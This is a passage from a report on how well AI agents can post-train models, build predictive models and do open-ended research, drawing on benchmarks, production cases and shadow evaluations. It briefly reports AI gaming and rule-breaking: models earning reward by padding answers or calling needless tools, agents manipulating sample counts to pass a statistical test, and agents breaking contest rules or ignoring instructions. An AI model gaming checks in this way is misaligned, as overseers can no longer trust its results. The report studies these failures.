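Agents may do badly at training partly because they lack the habits of experienced engineers. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, wrote some of these habits down as instructions and tools for an agent to use. The agent then works in a fixed cycle:

1. It reads its log of earlier experiments and sets a goal for the next one, with a criterion for success.
2. It checks how the benchmark presents its questions, prepares training data in that format, and removes duplicates, damaged examples and possible test data.
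3. It trains with one prescribed software package, starting with a small trial run.
4. It evaluates the model, reads 15 random answers, and decides whether each main type of failure comes from the data, the training or the prompt format.
5. It records what it did and what happened.

With these instructions, agents did better on the full PostTrainBench. The tests used an H20 chip instead of an H100, so the scores in this table aren't strictly comparable with those of Rank and colleagues.

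| Agent | Without the routine | With the routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1% | 19.6% |

The weaker model gained the most, which makes sense if the routine supplies knowledge that a stronger model already partly has. GPT-5.4's gains are less than twice the standard deviation that Rank and colleagues measured for it, but all three results are in the same direction. On one base model, Gemma-3-4B, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the routine.

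Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the routine one at a time, using Qwen3-4B. The agent scored 32.6% with the full routine and 26.7% with none. Removing the training instructions lowered the score to 20.2%, and removing either the evaluation instructions or the planning and logging instructions lowered it to about 24%. All three scores are lower than with no routine. An incomplete routine may be worse than none, or much of the difference may be chance. The results include no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes.

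The logs record 111 rounds of training and evaluation in the experiments with the full routine, which led to only seven lasting improvements. Scores most often improved after the agents made the training data and prompts more like the benchmark. Training on pairs of better and worse answers helped in only one of 35 attempts.

This method comes close to studying the test and writing data to fix the failures, which Rank and colleagues count as cheating. But AutoTrainess screens its data for leaks, and any good engineer looks at what a model gets wrong. The method is sound only if the agent reads those failures from a practice set rather than the final test.

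### Training a model that a company sells

OpenAI has reported a case from its own production work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short and rather vague prompt to find suitable training configurations, choose the chips, start the training script and make sure everything was running properly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

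Another OpenAI employee, Jason Liu, soon added that Sol hadn't invented the recipe. Most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run it. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, but still called it "a huge deal".

Sol worked at a much larger scale than the agents in PostTrainBench, and on a model that customers now use, but it had a tested recipe, whereas those agents had to come up with their own. OpenAI doesn't treat Sol as a fully automated researcher. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol, Terra and Luna below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

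Businesses may need to adapt a working training recipe more often than they need to develop a new one. A firm that has trained a good ticket sorter will need a new version whenever its products change, and perhaps another for a second language. Luna suggests that agents can do much of this repeat work before they can be trusted to build the first version alone.

### Why a narrow win can be enough

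An official model has to chat, reason, write code, handle several languages and refuse dangerous requests. The agents in PostTrainBench could train a model for just one benchmark. Rank and colleagues therefore warn that beating an official model on function calling doesn't mean an agent could build a good general assistant.

A firm that wants to sort support tickets doesn't need a general assistant. If a model puts 95% of messages in the right queue, it doesn't matter that training has made it worse at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. A model with four billion parameters is also cheap to run, and the firm can run it on its own computers to keep customers' messages private.

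*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes a company that made this work on a larger scale. It moved more than 200 internal applications onto one model and trained that model for its staff's actual requests. On the company's own test, the trained model scored 69.6, and a model about seven times its size scored 65.8. The company chose the test, but a test that matches its requests is the right one for its purpose.

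That project also shows that an agent would have to learn to notice and fix cases where a model earns reward without doing the job. The company's engineers used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of three weaknesses, then merged the three. Each model found its own way to earn reward like this, for instance by calling tools it didn't need or padding its answers, and each problem needed a different fix. The agents in PostTrainBench mostly avoided reinforcement learning, so they had little practice at noticing such problems, and several created problems of the same kind.

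Ticket sorting looks most like function calling, the task on which the agents did best. In both, the model reads a short request and produces a short output in a fixed format that a program can check exactly. The base model can probably understand the message already and mainly has to learn what the firm wants. Contract review is more like health advice and creative writing, where the outputs are long, another model grades them, and the agents made much less progress.

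The benchmark was easier than a firm's task in that someone had already defined success and written the scoring script, and the agents could download large public datasets for closely related tasks. A firm's old tickets exist only in its own archive, with whatever mistakes its staff made when they sorted them. But because the archive is private, an agent can't find the test answers on the internet.

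## Whether agents can build models from a company's own data

Many of the models a business could use are not language models. They might predict which customers are about to cancel their phone contracts, which bank payments are fraudulent, how many umbrellas a shop should order, or which pump in a factory will fail next. The data are mostly tables and time series, and sometimes images. The best model may be a set of decision trees that trains in minutes.

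AutoML programs such as Auto-sklearn and AutoGluon have automated part of this work for years, but people have to decide which models and settings the programs may try. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that these programs can't readily add a new algorithm or change the rest of the training system. Researchers later used language models for single steps, such as creating new columns from existing ones, and then let agents write the whole program. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that takes a folder of raw files, identifies what they contain, and writes and repairs code until it runs. Its success rate was 92% on 25 tasks with unprocessed data, though finishing a task doesn't necessarily mean the result is good.

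### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle contests into a test for agents. The contests include predicting taxi fares in New York and how quickly COVID-19 vaccines degrade. The agent gets the contest's description and data, and usually has 24 hours to submit predictions for a test set. It can check the format of its submission but doesn't see the score.

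A program then calculates where the predictions would have ranked among the human teams. A medal requires finishing in the top 10% if at least 1,000 teams took part, or in the top 40% if fewer than 250 did.

| Agent | Language model | Time per contest | Contests with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 hours | 63.1% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 hours | 70.7% |
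| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 hours | 76.0% |

Chen and colleagues ran Pro² Agent once for each time limit, so chance could explain the four more medals it won with an extra day. The rise since 2024 is far too large to be due to chance. Agents still do worse in harder contests. *AIBuildAI-2* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 82% of the contests that an engineer could handle in under two hours, but in 47% of those that would take over ten hours.

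Medals in old contests may overstate what agents can do. The human teams had older tools, and many published their solutions, which may be in a language model's training data. In 2024, Chan and colleagues disguised the contest descriptions and found that GPT-4o did just as well, but they don't claim this holds for later models. AIBuildAI-2 also consults a library of about 1,000 documents, and its designers add new contest write-ups to it.

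A live contest avoids this problem because nobody has published the answers. Zhang and colleagues entered one on predicting heart disease, where AIBuildAI-2 came 288th out of 4,371. The contest scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. AIBuildAI-2 scored 0.95529, while the older AIBuildAI scored 0.95492 and came 2,071st. AIBuildAI-2's model therefore placed nearly 1,800 places higher by ranking about 4 more pairs of patients in 10,000 correctly. For most businesses, the two models would be equally good. The contest is therefore better evidence that agents can build a competent model from a clean table than that one agent is better than another.

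Agents have also improved at training language models. Chen and colleagues list Claude Fable 5 at 41.8% on PostTrainBench, compared with 51.1% for the official models.

### Tables, forecasts and scientific data

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less time and less help. Its seven tasks include work with tabular data, a time series, images and text. The agent starts from a simple working model and has 40 to 120 minutes on one chip to improve it, without internet access. Seven agents tried each task five times, for 245 runs in total, and few runs failed outright. The most common failure was a model saved in a form that the scoring program couldn't load.

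On the table, where the model has to predict the type of forest from data about the land, every agent raised accuracy, from the starting model's 80.6% to averages between 95.6% and 97.2%. On the time series, where the model has to predict the temperatures of electricity transformers over the next 96 hours, the best agent reduced the average error by only 2%, and three of the seven agents did worse than the starting model.

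The starting model left little room for improvement, with an error of 0.384 compared with 0.375 for a good published result, so these results don't necessarily mean that agents are bad at forecasting. Many firms' demand forecasts also have little room for improvement. If a simple forecast already works well, an agent can easily replace it with something more complicated and slightly worse. Results also varied between runs. Kimi K2.6 had the best single run on this task, but its average was worse than the starting model's result.

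More experiments didn't lead to better models. Claude Opus 4.7 launched the fewest training scripts and had the highest overall score, while Qwen 3.6 Plus launched the most, many of them small variations on one design, and had the lowest score.

*NatureBench* (2026) tests whether agents can match published scientific results. Its 90 tasks come from papers in *Nature Methods* and other *Nature* journals, and the agent has four hours to match each result without seeing the paper's method. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of the tasks, but beat it by more than 10% on only 17.8%. Agents failed most often because they chose the wrong method (45% of failures) or ran out of computing budget (24%), and seldom because they misunderstood the task.

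Some of these failures were due to the time limit. Even when given the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced only 30 of the 90 results. A typical business task is also easier in one respect, because a firm can make money from a model that doesn't beat the best published method.

*NatureBench* used agents to turn published papers into tasks, each with data, hidden answers and a scoring program, and people confirmed the critical corrections. About 160 tasks passed all the checks on their construction. When agents then tried to solve them, the researchers had to drop about 70 because some leaked the answers and others had a metric that rewarded shortcuts. The papers already had a stated metric and public data, which is more than most firms start with.

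### When a longer search gives a worse model

An agent that trains many models normally picks the one with the best validation score, which is the score on examples kept out of training. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in searches of up to three days on 30 of the MLE-bench contests.

In one version, the agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, as in many earlier systems. In the other, the researchers fixed the split in advance. They gave the agents 80% of the data for training, used 10% to score each model during the search, and kept 10% to choose the final model. The agents never saw the answers for either of the smaller parts. The results below are average positions on the leaderboard, where 100 is first place:

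| Scoring | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed split with hidden answers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With self-reported scores, two more days of search produced no improvement, probably because the agent favored models that had scored well by luck. Suppose an agent trains 100 models that are all 80% accurate, and measures each with a random error whose standard deviation is one percentage point. The best of the 100 will appear to be about 82.5% accurate. If the agent later finds a model that really is 82% accurate, and measures it correctly, it will reject that model. A longer search makes the problem worse because the highest lucky score rises as the agent tests more models. A fixed split reduces the problem because every model is tested on the same difficult examples.

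Bugs can do more damage than luck. In one case, faulty scoring code gave a perfect score regardless of the data, so the search could make no further progress.

Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting, in which the search adapts the models to the particular validation examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found little sign of it, since choosing final models with the 10% of examples that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing them with the 10% that hadn't. They expect it could still become a problem in longer searches. A firm should therefore run the scoring program itself.

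### From one task to the next

Firms often build several models from the same records, so an agent might do better on the second model than on the first. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on series of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task. Each agent went through a series twice, once keeping its conversation and files from earlier tasks and once starting fresh on every task. In some series, which imitate a company's client database, the agent has to predict a different outcome from the same 150-column table in each task.

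All five agents found good models sooner when they kept their earlier work than when they started fresh. After a quarter of the time, their models scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average difference was 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better models (by 7.6 points), while the other four ended within a point of their fresh-start results. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

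Earlier work can also mislead an agent. In one case, very specific notes from previous tasks led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of model. A firm that retrains its models every quarter could save time by letting the agent keep its files, but it should occasionally compare the result with that of a run without those files.

### What someone has to decide first

In all of these benchmarks, someone had already decided what to predict, collected the answers and chosen the metric. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their contests have clear problem statements and clean, well-documented data, whereas in real research, finding the dataset and the metric is part of the problem. Fang and colleagues add that preparing the data in advance may make an agent look more capable than it would be in practice. The results so far therefore show only that agents can build models for tasks that someone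 has prepared.

The preparation starts with labels, the recorded outcomes from which the model learns. A firm also has to say what each kind of mistake costs:

| Model | Source of labels | Weakness of the labels | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (customers leaving) | Cancellations | Some customers stop buying without cancelling | An unnecessary discount | A lost customer |
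| Fraud | Complaints and investigations | Nobody investigated most payments | An angry customer with a blocked card | The stolen money |
| Machine failure | Repair logs | Few failures, because staff replace worn parts early | An unnecessary inspection | A stopped production line |

An agent can count cancellations, but it can't tell from a company's data whether a customer who has bought nothing for three months has left, so someone at the company has to decide.

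The test set should also come from a later period than the training data, because a firm will always use its model to predict the future. With a random split, a model can train on customers from November and then be tested on what others did in October. The November data may reflect a price rise that did not appear in any data available in October. Random splits, which *AIRA2* used, are fine for many contests.

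### An invented churn example

The most dangerous mistake is data leakage, in which the training data include information the model won't have when it makes real predictions. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A subscription business has 20,000 customers, and about 1,000 of them leave in any 60 days. It asks an agent for a model that predicts who will leave, and it tests the model on records from an earlier period with the same numbers of customers and leavers. The records include a closure code that staff enter when they close an account. They entered it for 950 of the 1,000 customers who left.

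A model that looks only at this field finds 950 of the 1,000 leavers without a single false alarm. It can't distinguish the other 50 from customers who stayed, so it ranks them correctly half the time. Its AUC is therefore

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

The best model without the field has an AUC of 0.72. An agent that follows the score will submit the model with 0.975.

The firm then runs this model on its 20,000 current customers. None of them has left yet, so the closure code is empty for all of them. The model gives everyone the same low score and identifies none of the next 1,000 to leave. Its accuracy is still 95%, because 95% of customers stay.

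Hiding the answers from the agent wouldn't have prevented this, because the hidden test set has the same field. A later test period wouldn't have helped either, because the firm took all the records from today's database, where everyone who left during the test period already has a closure code.

Rebuilding each customer's record as it stood on the day of the prediction helps keep out information that was recorded later. This is easy if the database keeps a history of changes. If it overwrites old values, the firm may have to start saving copies and wait until it has enough of them. A good agent might well suspect a field called "closure code", but the date of the last support call looks harmless, even though the customer may have cancelled during that call. The agent would have to ask the people who enter the data. The safest test is to store the model's predictions for today's customers,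 wait 60 days without acting on them, and then check who left.

### Costs and drift

The model with an AUC of 0.72 may still be useful, depending on what the firm does with it. Suppose a retention offer costs $10 and persuades one in five of the customers who were about to leave, and a customer who stays is worth $200. An offer to someone who will leave with probability p pays for itself if

p × 1/5 × $200 > $10

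so p has to be above 25%. The firm can now choose how many of the highest-ranked customers get the offer (these numbers are invented too):

| Offers sent | Leavers among them | Customers kept | Value kept | Cost of offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 300 | 60 | $12,000 | $20,000 | –$8,000 |
| 400 | 120 | 24 | $4,800 | $4,000 | +$800 |

The same model loses money in one case and makes a little in the other. AUC can't show this because it measures only how well the model ranks customers, not what its mistakes cost. An agent can do the rest of the calculation once the firm supplies the three figures. It can't find the $200 in the customer table, and it probably can't find the one-in-five figure there either unless the firm has tried such offers before.

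Like the ticket sorter, the churn model needs monitoring for drift, a change in the customers or in what makes them leave. If a competitor halves its prices, the people most likely to cancel may no longer be those who complain a lot. An agent could check every day whether the inputs have changed, but the firm has to wait 60 days to find out whether the predictions were right.

The offers also change the data. If a customer was about to leave but stayed because of the discount, the prediction will look like a false alarm, and a model retrained on such records would learn to predict that similar customers will stay. To avoid this, the firm can withhold the offer from a small random group and use their data to measure and retrain the model. The firm will lose a few customers this way, so a manager has to agree to it.

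### Agents working on models in service

Some large companies already let agents improve models that their customers use. At YouTube, agents propose changes to the system that ranks videos, test them on stored data, and then try the best ones on real users. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) reports that, on a YouTube-wide metric, the agents' improvements were on average larger than those from 64% of the changes people had launched in the previous six months. This is strong evidence because it comes from real users and compares the agents with professional engineers, but it doesn't show how many of the agents' proposals failed.

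*MLE Agents* (2026) reports a 0.23% increase in searches in another large recommendation system. People still set the objective, redirected the agents when necessary, reviewed the final model and controlled the test on users. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. The agent works alone until it has a candidate with good results on stored data. Engineers then choose which candidates to try on users, and people decide on the full release after a review. Meta (2026) has also built an agent that runs experiments on its ad-ranking models.

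The evidence is weaker elsewhere. *RecSys Factory* (2026) covers three lines of business over 78 days, but its third case is a single session. It reports gains of 10% to 45% among groups of users in one line of business, without confidence intervals for those groups. *AgentX* (June 2026) still described it as an open question whether agents could keep delivering gains in live systems, rather than complete a task in a controlled environment.

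All of these accounts come from people who built the systems, and none is about a churn, fraud, demand or machine-failure model at an ordinary firm, so they are little evidence that such a firm could leave the work to an agent. Recommendation is an especially favorable case because a working model already exists and millions of users show within days whether a change is better. The hypothetical subscription business would have to wait 60 days for each result. It would also need about 28,000 customers in each of two groups to detect a fall in churn from 5% to 4.5% by the usual statistical standards, and it has only 20,000 in total.

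## Research with a fixed score and research without one

Known methods are enough to train a churn model or a ticket sorter, but some tasks have no known method yet. A firm might want a model that notices which protections a contract leaves out, and perhaps nobody knows what data or training method would teach it to do that. Training the model then requires research, and how well an agent can do this research may depend on whether someone has already chosen a score for it to improve. Without a score, the agent also has to decide what would count as an answer to the research question.

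*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of AI research give the agent a fixed score to improve. PostTrainBench and the Kaggle contests both do this.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as efficiently as possible. In one track, contestants may change little except the optimizer (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights) and related settings. Their score is the number of training steps the model takes to reach a validation loss of 3.28.

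Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. A program takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that came next, and averages −ln p over all tokens. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among about 27 equally likely tokens.

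Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs. Opus got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

The agents relied heavily on ideas that people had posted during the contest. Opus found one of its most useful, a variant of the standard optimizer, only because it looked at the latest proposals after the researchers had to restart it. In a separate round, the researchers accepted only new ideas, and neither agent beat the baseline. The researchers also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or fixated on one method. In its first session, Opus stopped to ask for directions and sat idle for about 22 hours, despite instructions to keep going.

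For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company ran a larger test in August 2026, with 153 runs, 18 models and no internet access. Each run had eight H200 chips. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed human record was 2,600. The share of this gap that an agent closes is

(3,290 − agent's best result) / (3,290 − 2,600)

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed | Length of best run |
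|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at that point could be chance. Its final lead comes from a run three times as long. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance.

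Prime Intellect reports that almost all the models found the same winning ideas but differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or mistook their own bugs for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 lost a useful method twice this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with different random seeds and went back to rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 beat its own best result by retrying an old setting. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that improved the result together, even though each change made it worse alone.

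None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect can't tell whether the cause is the contest or the models. This limit matters less to a firm than to an AI lab, because the firm doesn't need a new method if a new combination of old ones trains a good contract reviewer.

The score was also hard to cheat. To claim a result, an agent had to run its recipe eight times on random seeds it couldn't change. The average loss had to fall below 3.28 by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand times. Prime Intellect introduced such rules because agents in earlier runs had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

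### Turning a question into a number

Some research that sounds open-ended has a fixed score because people gave it one. In the weak-to-strong project by Wen and colleagues, for example, agents worked on how people could supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The agents only had to raise a score, so they didn't have to decide what an answer would look like. The score measured how much of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model a method closed. If the weak model gets 60%, and the strong one gets 80% when trained on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% with the weak model's labels closes half of the gap. The agents closed 97% of it. Because the project had a fixed score, Kirgis and colleagues list it among verifiable tasks.

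The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the high score was only a partial answer to the original question. The same could happen with contracts. An agent could raise the share of lawyers' flags that a model reproduces, but if the lawyers never flagged missing clauses, the score wouldn't measure whether the model could find them.

### OpenAI's loss record

Loss also measures progress in pretraining at full scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to use the measure for shared safety standards.

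*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and has fallen at a rate of about 14% a year since.

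These figures show how fast OpenAI's base models improved, but they don't show who or what improved them. AI agents may have helped, but so may larger training runs and ideas that people had worked on for years. The ratio of seven is also high partly because there had been so little progress before.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) suggests that loss could drop suddenly without any contribution from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI also used its accumulated computing power at that point, loss would drop suddenly. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it is the hypothesis that other explanations have to improve on.

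The older data fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

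Loss also leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a fall in loss isn't the same as a gain in ability (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on a general index of capability (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The sudden change in 2026 may also be specific to loss, since two capability indexes don't show it (Techkoll 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

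According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027. The loss record is not enough to confirm that this burst has already begun.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks more directly at AI's contribution. It attributes most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the rate could have risen by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

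The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's progress, which doubled in speed in late 2025, may have been a delayed effect of the training method used for reasoning models rather than a result of using agents. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and agents were still too weak then to have been the cause. Comparing similar research projects with and without agents would provide better evidence than either company's trend.

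### Peer review as a test

When research has no fixed score, someone has to judge it. Several developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop, and one of them scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted into the main program of a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

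Kirgis and colleagues consider this a weak test, because conference reviewing is overstretched and partly random. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Reviewers also don't have to check every technical detail.

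Generating papers is cheap, and developers can keep quiet about rejections. If a poor paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

Outsiders often lack the material to check the research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that the findings were new.

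### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main question from a paper that wasn't yet public, gave it to an agent, and had one of the paper's authors grade the result like a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the grader had spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first is about whether a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behavior, can be broken down into traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The second, which is close to a problem that many firms have, is about building an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new cases, before anyone knows the correct answers. The alarm should ignore harmless changes in the data, and it has to use the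 special features of one type of model, of which TabPFN is the best-known example.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. It had:

- six days, including a 24-hour extension
- $3,000 in model credits, plus a budget for chips
- a computer of its own and full access to the web
- a second agent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it, along with three outside AI reviewing tools.

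People fixed a bug in OpenClaw, granted the extension and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice on the research. The authors graded the finished papers as follows:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
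| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey before the experiment, 9 of 11 of the researchers' colleagues had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas.

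The research went wrong after that. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It then spent most of its remaining time writing a paper to argue that no alarm of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work, but a few failures don't rule out every other signal.

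From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which they failed:

1. They misjudged what a publishable paper requires. Both relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented weak negative results as findings.
2. They didn't solve problems creatively. When a review criticized the design of an experiment, they added caveats or narrowed the claim instead of designing a better experiment.
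3. They didn't abandon failing approaches. They reran experiments and made small corrections, but neither started again, even with days left.
4. They managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.
5. They lost track of their instructions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

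The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. This doesn't show that it could be used to train better research agents, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would also never have recommended acceptance. The agent was also too lenient, mostly giving "weak reject" to papers that the authors considered clear rejections.

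The researchers found no reward hacking. The agents gave up their more attractive claims when the experiments failed, and reported the negative results honestly.

### A second model, and the limits of the test

The failures could have been due to OpenClaw or to Claude, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program. Sol had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas. That left little to test the best idea properly or write the paper. Sol used a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas Opus had relied mainly on artificial changes. But like Opus, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

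Two papers are a small sample, and both called for original ideas. The results may not apply to research that extends known work in small steps, which is probably what most firms need. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These biases could easily turn a borderline acceptance into a borderline rejection, but they are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, especially as the graders pointed to specific errors.

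The experiment also had no human comparison, since nobody gave a researcher the same question with a six-day deadline. The original papers took months of work, and a person might have failed too. But lack of time can't be the main reason the agents failed, because they dropped their best ideas within hours.

The models are also no longer the best available. In the August speedrun, Opus 4.8 and Sol each closed less than 40% of the gap, compared with 54% for Opus 5 and 82% for Fable 5. The stronger models did well partly because they went back to ideas they had rejected too early, which the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to do. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, though Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

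### Why an agent can choose good experiments and still write a bad paper

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* reported a much more favorable result on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designs the experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

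A newer model explains part of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or three and a half months of progress at that rate. Models would then have been roughly level with the best experts in early summer 2026, around when Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents. If Opus 4.8 was close to the trend, it could already choose experiments about as efficiently as a very good researcher, but the grader still rejected its paper.

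The two tests measure different abilities. *TasteVal* compares efficiency, which requires a common standard for how far each attempt got, so someone must have already defined progress on its tasks. In a shadow evaluation, the agent has to judge whether a result is worth having and whether to keep going or start again.

In the shadow evaluations, the Opus agents ran experiments that were too small to support their conclusions even though they had plenty of credits left, so efficiency wasn't what they lacked either. A skill that gets more information from each hour of computing helps only if the agent keeps working on the right question.

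For the contract reviewer, this suggests that people should decide what counts as a missing protection and which results would make them give up on a method, and that agents should design and run the experiments. A firm can check whether it still needs this division of labor by running its own shadow evaluation. It would give an agent a problem that its data scientists have just solved, with the same data but no access to their work, and ask a specialist who wasn't involved to grade both solutions without knowing which is which.

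## Making checks for work that has none

Contract review, like most office work, has no proof checker and no old program to compare against. The argument that AI will automate whatever can be checked applies to this work only if people can build the checks. Developers have tried writing rubrics, using language models as judges, simulating workplaces, and splitting jobs into parts that are easier to check.

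### From a rubric to a reward

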